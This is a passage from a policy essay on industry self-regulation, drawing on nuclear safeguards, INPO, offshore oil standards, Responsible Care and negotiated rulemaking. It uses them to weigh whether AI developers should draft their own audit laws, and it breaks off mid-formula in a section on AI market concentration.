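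The drafters did not all read the text the same way. Ungerer wrote that the country and the agency would define the strategic points jointly, while Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission wrote that the agency would select them. Imai admitted that delegates had sometimes agreed to words without sharing an understanding of them. This left much to be settled in each country's later arrangements, where its government could argue its case again.

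Kratzer thought the system strong because a finding of no cheating would rest on objective evidence rather than the inspected country's word. The agency could make some routine inspections unannounced, and could ask for a special inspection if the routine ones left it unsure. But the evidence came almost entirely from material and plants that the country had declared. Careful measurement can reveal that plutonium is missing from a declared reactor, but it can't reveal a second building that the country has kept secret.

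Iraq exploited this gap. It had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine reason to enter. The agency could still account for the material Iraq had declared, so the system had worked in a narrow sense. Special inspections were supposed to cover such cases, but they required the agency to suspect something and the government to cooperate. North Korea refused the agency's request for one in 1993.

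In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. A country that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and work that involves no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice or less and take swabs to check dust for traces of enrichment. Countries may still use managed access to protect commercial secrets. The protocol therefore kept much of the protection that industry wanted in 1971 while giving inspectors a better chance of finding something undeclared. This suggests that the two aims were less opposed than the first negotiators feared. The protocol's main weakness is that adoption is voluntary.

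Commercial caution explains only part of the original gap. The Soviet delegate, whose country had no private nuclear industry to protect, also praised the limits, partly because they respected the rights of sovereign states. Some of the techniques adopted later were also immature in 1971. Still, the rules went more than twenty years without a major revision, and the need for one became clear only after a war. An auditor who tests only the AI models on a developer's own list would likewise miss any models left off it.

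### The nuclear industry inspects itself

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants responded the same year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. The teams include staff on loan from other plants, so they know what to look for. The companies oversee INPO but also gave it authority to press individual members to change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, calls this an unusual step in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

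INPO's members helped develop the criteria and then committed themselves to meeting them. Papers in the NRC (2020) online library give some idea of the work involved. Evaluations of single plants from the early 1980s are about 35 to 50 pages long, and a draft of the criteria from August 1982, marked up with changes, is 103 pages. INPO was therefore revising its standard within three years of its founding, even though there had been no second meltdown.

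INPO gives plants ratings that the industry's chief executives see but the public does not. A poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of peers and reportedly raises what the plant pays for insurance. The secrecy is meant to help plant managers speak more freely to inspectors, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the inspections are any good. When someone requested INPO reports under freedom of information law, the NRC (2019) consulted INPO, which replied that it considered the reports confidential commercial information.

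The NRC makes this private system much more forceful. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that INPO has twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The paper quotes Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO and called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A member that ignores INPO's private criticism risks being reported to the NRC and facing public action, though INPO seldom has to report anyone.

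Regulators can also rely too heavily on a private inspector. In 1990 two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies, to review the relationship between the NRC and INPO. According to the GAO (1991), they wrote that INPO's evaluations could usefully supplement the NRC's own work if the NRC used them properly. The two organisations have remained close, and they jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's report to other governments on its nuclear safety.

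Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. This is probably right, but it is hard to prove. Nearly every American plant joined at about the same time, so there is no similar group of non-members to compare them with, and government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

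### A voluntary standard for offshore oil

The American Petroleum Institute (API) has written technical standards for the oil industry since 1924 and also lobbies for it. Both roles mattered when the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, considered new safety rules. In late 1991, API asked the agency to wait while API wrote its own standard, according to the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*. The agency agreed and spent two years taking part in API's committees.

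The result, published in May 1993, was Recommended Practice 75. It describes how a company should organise safety, for instance by analysing hazards, controlling changes to equipment, training staff and auditing the whole programme. According to the commission, the first edition lacked a key element of normal safety management and did not cover drilling rigs. Oil Change International is a campaign group, but here it is repeating the commission's findings.

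The standard stayed voluntary for 17 years, and companies' use of it fell. According to *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), the federal rule that made the standard compulsory, operators responsible for 98% of offshore production said in 1998 that they had a programme based on it. By 2006 that share had dropped to about 60%. In 2009 only 54% of operators had a programme, and some of those programmes left out parts of the standard. The 2009 figure counts companies rather than production, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

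In June 2009 MMS proposed to require just four parts of the standard, including hazard analysis and written operating procedures. Most of the comments it received said the programme should stay voluntary. Most also called the industry's safety record excellent, and many pointed out that the agency had been satisfied with the voluntary programme as recently as 2003. API and two other trade associations said that rewriting existing programmes would not prevent accidents. The comment period closed in September 2009. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. The following month the Interior Department's *Increased Safety Measures Report* recommended compulsory safety management, and in October the government required the whole standard.

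It did so through incorporation by reference, in which a regulation names a particular edition of a private document and orders companies to follow it. The government gets a detailed text that engineers already understand, and a 1996 law requires agencies to adopt private standards where they can. The drawback is that much of the law then consists of text that the industry drafted and an agency may not have the expertise to question. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, cite the commission's finding that MMS lacked enough expert staff to enforce its rules or make up for their gaps. The edition also stays fixed until the agency acts again, and the 2010 rule made a 2004 edition binding.

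Offshore regulation already relied heavily on rules drafted by industry. On 28 April 2010, eight days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Federal Register (2010) published a routine update that adopted 21 revised industry documents and 17 reaffirmed ones. One consideration in choosing the revised documents was whether they would impose undue cost on the companies.

The October rule let the agency fine a company or bar it from operating offshore. It was weaker on audits, because a company could use its own qualified staff instead of an outside auditor. The agency expected a large operator to spend about $15,000 a year on audits, out of about $1.7 million on the whole programme. A second rule followed on 5 April 2013, according to *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2018), and required an accredited outside auditor to lead the audits. The compulsory programme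 with outside auditors came more than twenty years after API asked for a delay.

An earlier rule might not have prevented the explosion. In its cost estimates, the agency assumed that all operators with a lot of offshore activity already had a safety programme, and BP, which ran the well, was a very large operator. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes BP as having good policies but poor practice. BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Over the same period it had a series of serious accidents, including a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. BP tracked its injury rate closely, but that rate is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

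The commission also describes a survey of the rig's crew in March 2010, five weeks before the explosion. Transocean, which operated the rig, had requested the survey. The reviewers found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Yet 46% of the crew thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions, and the reviewers believed front-line crews probably did not know about all the hazards they faced. The review reported these problems, but its overall verdict was reassuring, and the people who could have stopped the work did not act on them.

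Britain, Norway and Canada had taken a different approach after accidents in the 1980s, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Their governments set minimum standards and still rely on the company's knowledge, but the company must identify the risks of each installation and persuade the regulator that it can manage them. The commission faulted API for resisting efforts to bring this approach to the United States. Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission accepted that API was a reliable writer of standards but thought its other activities compromised that role. API replied that a single accident should not cast doubt on a whole industry.

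The commission wanted oil companies to create a body like INPO. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for the British rail industry, stresses that this body was meant to supplement government regulation. The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 (American Petroleum Institute, 2020).

### Responsible Care and toxic pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak also hurt American chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that its members ratified in October 1989. Nash, who studied such codes, observed that trade associations impose them when the public thinks an industry cannot control itself.

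Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices between them. Every member of the association had to adopt it. The pollution code asked companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

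King and Lenox tested whether this worked. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, so the researchers could compare members with non-members. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

A factory's total emissions, E, are the sum of its chemical releases, each weighted by the chemical's danger, because a pound of arsenic does much more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. The weight is one divided by the number of pounds above which the government requires emergency action for an accidental spill. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 for rubbing alcohol, so 100 pounds of arsenic add 100 to the total, while 100 pounds of rubbing alcohol add 0.02.

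They then estimated E*, the value E would normally have for a factory with the same number of employees, in the same narrow branch of the industry and the same year. The factory's relative emissions are E − E*, put on a standard scale. A positive score means the factory is dirtier than others like it. The researchers averaged the scores across each firm's factories, giving larger factories more weight, and measured how the firm's score changed from year to year.

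Companies that joined tended to be large and well known, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. They also tended to pollute more than similar firms. Once in the programme, they improved more slowly than companies outside it. Members kept reducing pollution at about their old pace after 1990, while the rest of the industry sped up.

This result depends on the method. Dirty companies may have joined because they had problems that were hard to fix, in which case the programme did not cause their slow progress. King and Lenox therefore ran a second test that controlled for lasting differences between firms, and found no significant effect in either direction. But that test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did, so it could easily miss a real effect. Neither test gives any sign that the programme helped, and together they don't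 firmly establish that it did harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, covering 1988 to 2001. They also tried to account for companies choosing whether to join, by looking for something that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. That pressure should not by itself make a Dow plant in Louisiana cleaner, so any change in Louisiana can reasonably be attributed to the programme. The reasoning fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant. The researchers ran statistical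 checks for this, but they can't rule it out completely.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of normal progress. The exact figure is uncertain, because the earlier version, with a somewhat smaller sample, found no average reduction and an increase of 7–9% in only some of its tests. Neither version supports the idea that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

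Membership might increase pollution because a company that can point to the industry's code looks responsible. Its neighbours and regulators may then leave it alone, which lets it spend less on cleaning up. King and Lenox describe the codes as a potential "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. Responsible Care helped the industry in other ways. Barnett and King found that it reduced the damage that members' troubles did to other chemical companies, and King reports in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that it raised chemical firms' share prices by easing public concern. The companies had set out to achieve these benefits, which do little for people living near their plants.

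The evidence on accidents is much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years, using a similar method. It estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A simpler method, which matches each member's plant to a similar plant outside the programme, also gave a reduction, but a much smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

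The same programme, which had no penalties, seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion can wreck a company's own equipment and kill its workers, so managers already wanted to prevent explosions and could use good advice, whereas legal emissions mostly harm other people. A code that only shares good practice can help companies do what they already want to do, but it gives them little reason to do anything else.

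### What outside certification changed

Critics had long blamed the weak results on the lack of outside checks, and the industry came to agree. A representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. The association made outside certification of the whole system compulsory from 2005. Every member had until the end of 2007 to pass audits of its headquarters and plants by accredited firms, and had to renew its certificate every three years.

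This gave researchers a rare chance to study the effect of an industry adding auditors to a scheme that had relied on self-assessment. They compared members with other chemical companies before and after 2005. If certification worked, members should have improved relative to the other companies.

Third-party certification did not measurably change the performance of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, and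 some benefits may have taken longer than five years to appear, but the results suggest that auditors did not transform the programme.

The content of the audits is the most likely explanation. According to an earlier draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass by setting an easy goal and documenting it well.

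Certification may also have come too late to matter much. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so most of what the auditors checked was already compulsory. Two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certificates, found that certified facilities reduced pollution more than others did. But companies generally choose to seek that certificate, whereas Responsible Care imposed certification on every member, including unwilling ones. Audits of management systems can probably help a willing company, but the chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect them to change how an unwilling one behaves.

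### What separates the better results from the worse

| | Who wrote the rules | What they covered | What they missed | What led to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Governments, several with large nuclear industries | Declared nuclear material, checked mostly at agreed points | Undeclared sites and activities | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 |
| INPO | Nuclear companies | How well each plant runs | Some serious faults, as at Davis-Besse | Three Mile Island led to its founding; early revisions needed no new accident |
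| Recommended Practice 75 | API, with the regulator on its committees | How operators organise offshore safety | At first, drilling rigs; later, operators that did not join | Deepwater Horizon |
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | Management practices | Actual levels of pollution | Falling outside support, and laws that had caught up |

INPO probably has the best record of the four, although nuclear companies had as much control over its rules as oil and chemical companies had over theirs. Its better record therefore can't be due to who wrote the first draft, and has more to do with the consequences of a bad inspection. A regulator could shut down a nuclear plant that ignored INPO. An oil company that ignored Recommended Practice 75 before 2010 broke no rule, and a chemical company that neglected Responsible Care risked disapproval from its peers. King and Lenox similarly suggest that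 self-regulation needs penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge.

Incentives also matter, because Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents with hardly any penalties. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to let the others make the effort. Nuclear companies were less tempted, because another meltdown anywhere in the country could have closed all their plants, and because regulation limited the competition between them. Oil companies compete harder, and many kept drilling profitably after Deepwater Horizon. So a body modelled on INPO would probably work less well for oil than INPO did for nuclear power, unless it had a stronger regulator behind it.

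The scope of inspection also matters. Strong penalties would not have exposed Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, because inspectors had no evidence that would have triggered them. Outside auditors did not make Responsible Care effective, because they checked paperwork rather than results. A regime needs inspectors who can look beyond what a company has declared, and a standard that covers results as well as paperwork. Companies tend to resist these two requirements more than the general idea of an audit, so including them is a better sign that an industry's draft is serious than agreeing to be audited.

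These conditions are only reasonable guesses, because they come from four cases, all in different industries. The conditions can also disappear. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (July 2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association, supported a presidential order to overhaul the NRC and asked for an approach that would help companies build more reactors sooner. Some of the changes may be overdue, since a slow regulator is not necessarily a safe one. But if the NRC became less willing to shut a badly run plant, INPO's private warnings would lose some of their force, even if INPO's own rules did not change.

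## Does letting industry draft first make the rules easier to accept?

Companies often find it easier to accept a rule they helped write, which is one reason governments let them produce the first draft. But others have to accept the rule too, including legislators who may have to vote for it, the public who must live with it, and foreign governments that may object to its effect on their firms. A draft that pleases one of these groups can annoy another.

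In 1990 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require cleaner petrol in smoggy areas. The EPA used negotiated rulemaking to draft the proposal with car makers, oil companies, producers of renewable fuel and environmental groups. They reached a deal that one news report called "nearly litigation-proof", but the rule annoyed several of them.

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) reports that Texaco and the American Petroleum Institute went to court within ten days of the EPA publishing the final rule in 1994, because it would have made public some data that refiners wanted to keep confidential. The institute had taken part in the negotiations. A trade association of tanker-truck companies, which had no representative at the talks, also sued. The rule made its members liable if the fuel they carried fell below the standard. Drivers complained of headaches, dizziness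 and higher prices. Venezuela and Brazil then persuaded the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated against foreign refiners, and it became the first American regulation the organisation struck down.

Most of the good evidence on joint drafting comes from negotiated rulemaking. This is a mild version of letting industry draft first, since officials and environmental groups also help write the rules. Outsiders would probably be less willing to accept a draft written by companies alone.

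### Why drafting first might help or hurt

Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, write that supporters expected negotiation to produce better information, among other benefits. When an agency writes a rule in the usual way, it publishes a proposal and asks for comments. Each side then has a reason to take an extreme position, submit large amounts of evidence and hide what it would settle for. People who have to reach an agreement must decide which points matter most to them, and they can warn each other about requirements that will not work.

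Supporters also thought that people who had agreed to a text would feel some ownership of it and be less likely to sue or delay complying. Research in social psychology gives some support to the related idea that people accept a decision more readily if they had a fair say in it. This effect seems strongest when the decision goes against them. A company might therefore accept a stricter audit than it wanted if it thought officials had listened to its objections.

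But a first draft also shapes the discussion that follows. Suppose AI developers draft an audit law under which each company lists the models auditors may examine. Critics might get the list lengthened without anyone seriously discussing whether auditors should choose the models themselves. By the time the public sees the text, the people who negotiated it may also be unwilling to reopen a compromise that took them a year to reach.

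People who were left out have reason to distrust the result, particularly if the agency chose the participants. Better information does not always bring agreement either, because people who study a rule closely may find more in it to dislike.

### Did negotiation save time or prevent lawsuits?

American officials promoted negotiated rulemaking mainly as a way to finish rules sooner and stay out of court. Coglianese tested both claims. He found that by the end of 1996, federal agencies had announced 67 negotiations, abandoned 13 of them and finished 35 rules, less than 0.1% of all the final rules they issued from 1983 to 1996. The EPA had completed 12, more than any other agency, so he compared those with other EPA rules.

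| | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time to finish | 777 days | 872 days |
| Average time if three unfinished negotiations had ended in December 1996 | 1,129 days | 1,108 days |
| Challenged in court | 6 of 12, or 50% | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

The times in the comparison group come from an earlier study of 150 substantial EPA rules. That study found that negotiation saved eleven months, but it included only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick. With all 12 included, the saving shrank to about three months. Even that may be an overestimate, because Coglianese measured from the EPA's announcement that it would negotiate, which left out months of preparation. Negotiations also took up much more of the participants' time while they lasted.

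The claim that negotiation reduced lawsuits relied on a false baseline. Officials and scholars had said for years that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, and a White House review reported that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%. Coglianese traced the 80% figure to speeches by a former head of the EPA and found no analysis behind it. Court records showed 411 cases against the 1,568 rules the agency issued from 1987 to 1991, or 26%. The 35% rate for significant rules on air pollution and waste is a fairer comparison, since the EPA did not negotiate minor rules.

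Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. But the data don't support the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits either.

Philip Harter, the lawyer who did the most to develop negotiated rulemaking, disputed these findings. According to Freeman and Langbein, he said Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a finished one. After making those corrections, he calculated that negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32%. He also argued that none of the lawsuits challenged a rule that matched what the negotiators had agreed, so the EPA might have provoked the suits by changing the agreed text.

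Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, rejected all of this and accused Harter of disregarding basic standards of research. He had already pointed out in 1997 that outsiders had sued over rules the participants found acceptable. For example, a power station's owners and environmental groups agreed on a plan to reduce the haze the station caused over the Grand Canyon. Five irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity then sued because they expected to pay more for it. They lost, but the case took a year and a half.

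The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Harter's point matters if a government wants to know whether companies will stand by a text they have agreed to, but a government that wants its rule to survive must also consider the irrigation districts. For an AI audit law, the equivalent might be a hospital or a small software firm that builds on a developer's model and that the law makes responsible for records it does not have.

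Lawsuits are also a crude measure of acceptance. A company can resist a rule by complying late or only in part, and a group that strongly opposes a rule may not be able to afford a lawyer. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts ruled on challenges to only 8% of the EPA's 90 standards for toxic air pollution. The lack of rulings on the other 92% doesn't show that everyone accepted them.

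### Were the participants more satisfied?

Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed just over 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations, and then about 50 people who had been involved in six rules that the agency wrote in the usual way. They matched the two sets of rules by date, subject, complexity and other features. Participants rated the process and the rule from −5 ("could not be worse") to +5 ("could not be better").

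The negotiators gave an average overall rating of 2.1, and 79% of their ratings were positive. Freeman and Langbein report that the negotiators were more satisfied than the people in the conventional group. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the type of rule, each person's type of organisation and how much the rule benefited that organisation.

The biggest difference was in how much people learned. Among the negotiators, 62% said they had gained technical information, a better grasp of the issue or knowledge of other groups' positions, compared with 17% in the conventional group. They learned mostly from each other and much less from the EPA. This is good evidence that negotiation brings out information, but it did not bring out everything. When negotiators explained why information was missing, 31% of their explanations were that someone had it and did not share it.

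It is less clear why the negotiators were more satisfied. They may have valued a fair process, or they may have wanted to believe that their months of work had been worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein think the reason hardly matters, since the participants accepted the rule either way. It would matter for an audit law, though, because a company might be proud of the text it negotiated but stop supporting it when the auditors ask for something awkward.

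The sample also probably underrepresented unhappy negotiators. Coglianese noted that seven of the eight negotiations had succeeded, and that only six of the 101 people interviewed came from the one that failed. The researchers had dropped a bitter negotiation over protecting farmworkers from pesticides because they had trouble finding the participants. EPA staff, who gave the highest ratings of any group, appeared only in the negotiated sample. In preliminary results, 85% of negotiators and 76% of the others said that the benefits of taking part at least matched the costs, a difference small enough to be chance.

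Among participants from environmental groups, 41% said they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of those from general business. Large companies spent an average of $432,000 on research for a negotiation, while state governments spent $2,260, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. Some small organisations said they felt they had to take part because staying away might damage their interests.

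The same groups were at a disadvantage when the EPA wrote rules in the usual way. About as many people complained of disproportionate influence in conventional rulemaking (44%) as in negotiations (48%), and Freeman and Langbein concluded that negotiation did not make capture worse. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, found inequality in both processes but thought the outcomes of negotiated rules might be more unequal. This is roughly what one would expect if negotiation makes officials listen more closely to participants and richer groups can send better-prepared representatives.

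These studies don't cover people who took no part in the negotiations. In 2000 Freeman and Langbein knew of no study that had measured what outsiders thought of negotiated rules, and none that had tested whether companies obeyed them better. Negotiators were more likely to think that others would be able to comply, which might encourage them to comply too, but this had not been tested.

### Influence before the official draft

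Companies can shape a rule without formally negotiating it. Before an American agency proposes a rule, it often spends years collecting data and talking to the firms that will have to follow it. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed the EPA's rules on toxic air pollution from this stage through the period after each rule became final. They examined the agency's files to see who took part at each stage and what the EPA then changed.

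They found a high level of participation but stark imbalances between interest groups. Their explanation is that the agency needs information only the industry has, so officials have to talk to the companies. Officials who talk mostly to companies may come to see the problem as the companies do. The laws that give everyone equal access during the public comment period barely apply to these earlier conversations. Once the comment period opens, the proposal may be so long and technical that a group with two or three staff members cannot say much about it.

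Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act, an agency must announce a negotiation, generally hold the meetings in public and invite comments on the result. Private conversations with a few companies may shape a proposed rule just as much, with fewer outsiders present. An open negotiation could therefore be better than private talks, even if it does not prevent lawsuits.

Companies also keep talking to regulators after a rule is final, and those that accept one version may still fight the next. Makers of coke, a fuel used in steelmaking, negotiated a rule on oven emissions with the EPA in 1992 and 1993, and it was one of the six negotiated EPA rules for which Coglianese found no lawsuit. In 2023, the Biden administration proposed an update to the coke rules then in force, which were almost two decades old, according to E&E News' *Records show industry sway on toxic emissions rollback*. Under President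 Trump, the EPA gave the industry up to two more years to start tracking a cancer-causing pollutant around its plants. Coke companies had helped the agency make the case for this delay, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Records Show Industry Sway On Toxic Emissions Rollback*.

### How the default outcome limits the drafter

Legislators may also vote for a draft that is weaker than they would like. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why in 1978 with the agenda-setter model, in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. The result depends heavily on the default outcome, which is what happens if the proposal fails.

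Suppose the strictness of AI audits runs from 0 (no audits) to 10 (auditors can examine anything at any time). The legislature wants 7 and the developers want 3, and both prefer results closer to what they want. The developers write the draft. If the draft is x and the default is q, the legislature accepts when x is at least as close to 7 as q is:

|x − 7| ≤ |q − 7|

If there is no existing law, q is 0. That is 7 points from what the legislature wants, so it would accept any draft. The developers propose 3, which is what they want, and the legislature passes it because it prefers 3 to having no law.

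If a law at 5 already exists, the legislature rejects any draft below 5. The best the developers can do is propose 5, so they gain nothing from writing the draft. If the legislature can amend the draft freely, it changes any draft to 7.

| What happens if the draft fails | Drafts the legislature would accept | What the developers propose |
|---|---|---|
| No audits (0) | 0 to 10 | 3 |
| An existing law at 5 | 5 to 9 | 5 |
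| An existing law at 7 | Only 7 | 7 |
| An existing law at 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 |

In the last row, the default law is at 10, which is stricter than the 7 the legislature wants. The legislature will accept a draft at 4, because 4 is no further from 7 than 10 is. The developers can therefore get within one point of their own preference despite the harsh default. The most useful default for the legislature is 7, the law it wants.

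In the first two rows the developers' draft passes, and an observer might say in both cases that involving industry had produced an acceptable law. But the audits would be stricter in the second case, purely because of what would have happened if the draft had failed, so easy acceptance is poor evidence that a draft is good.

The Grand Canyon negotiation shows how a default can prompt agreement outside a legislature. The EPA had proposed that the power station cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days, at a cost of about $2 billion. The owners thought this too expensive, and the environmental groups wanted a 90% cut averaged over three hours. Both sides disliked the proposal enough to look for something better, and after two months they agreed on a 90% cut averaged over a year. The owners got more freedom to vary their emissions from day to day, and the environmental groups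 got a larger total reduction. Without the EPA's proposal, the owners would have had much less reason to negotiate.

Chemical companies faced similar pressure once the chemical weapons treaty seemed likely to go ahead without them. If Congress rejected a federal bill on AI audits, AI developers would still have to follow any state laws that remained in force.

### When the legislature lacks expertise

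The power to amend is less useful to a legislature that doesn't know how to write a good audit law. Suppose it aims for 7 on a scale of strictness but lacks technical knowledge, so its own text ends up at 4 half the time and 10 the other half, missing by 3 either way. At 4, it might leave a loophole that lets companies withhold their riskiest models. At 10, it may demand more access than it meant to, and so much testing that useful products come out months late.

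The developers know what each clause will do in practice, so they can offer a draft at exactly 4. That draft misses the legislature's target by 3, as the legislature's own draft would, so the legislature loses nothing by accepting it. If the developers offered 3, the draft would miss by 4, and the legislature would do better to write its own. The legislature therefore accepts a draft at 4, well short of what it wants, even though it was free to write another.

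In this example, the developers keep the whole benefit of their expertise, which nearly everyone who argues for involving industry says will improve the rules. If the legislature wrote its own law, the result would be either 1 or 7 points from what the developers want, an average of 4. With the developers' draft, it is 1 point away. The legislature is no better off than if it had written the law itself, because the draft gives it just enough to get it to accept.

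Hiring experts changes this, and can be good value even if the legislature never uses their drafts. Suppose that with their help the legislature's own text would land at 6 or 8, an average miss of 1. The developers would then have to offer 6. In this example, for misses of up to 3 points, each one-point reduction in the legislature's average miss makes the developers' draft one point stricter.

### What the model leaves out

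In the model, legislators know exactly how strict the draft is. Real audit laws can be strict in some respects and weak in others, so legislators who look mainly at a demanding standard may think they are getting a 7 when the auditors' access is closer to a 2. If developers understand the draft better than legislators do, the legislature might accept a 2 believing it is a 4, and drafting first would then do more damage than it does in the example.

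However, the model assumes that what each side wants is fixed. The interviews with EPA negotiators suggest that people learn a lot from each other, and some may change their minds. A developer that tries an audit and finds that its secrets stay safe might decide it can accept a 5. Companies also differ, and one that already has good records and strong security might want strict audits because they would cost its rivals more.

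The default can also change. After a serious accident, a law that had no chance may pass within weeks, and the companies' old draft then becomes much less appealing. This gives companies a reason to get a mild law passed early. They can also try to weaken the default, for example by lobbying against the existing law that would otherwise force them to make concessions.

The model ends with the legislature's vote, but companies still have to carry out the law. If they resent a law at 7 and obstruct the auditors, it might produce less real checking than a law at 5 that they helped write and are willing to follow. This is probably the best argument for letting them draft, but it depends on a link between participation and compliance, and Freeman and Langbein could not find any data on that link. The pollution record of Responsible Care, which chemical companies wrote for themselves, is not encouraging.

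Governments can also get information from companies without asking them for a first draft. They can run trial audits, like the trial inspections for the chemical weapons treaty, and require companies to explain what a given kind of access would cost. They can then write the text themselves. Companies could still object to particular clauses, but they would have to explain what was wrong with the existing text.

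## Does a sector of few companies make cooperation easier or capture likelier?

A government that wants to know what an AI audit would involve has only a handful of companies to ask, and they can easily talk to each other. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set standards for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days earlier, the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Both the plan and the accusation are plausible because so few companies can readily agree on either strict or weak rules.

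### Why a small group can cooperate

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often organise better than large ones. Suppose an audit body would cost C a year and save the industry V a year, perhaps by preventing accidents that would turn the public against AI. A company that gets a share s of the benefit will pay for the whole body by itself if

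s × V > C

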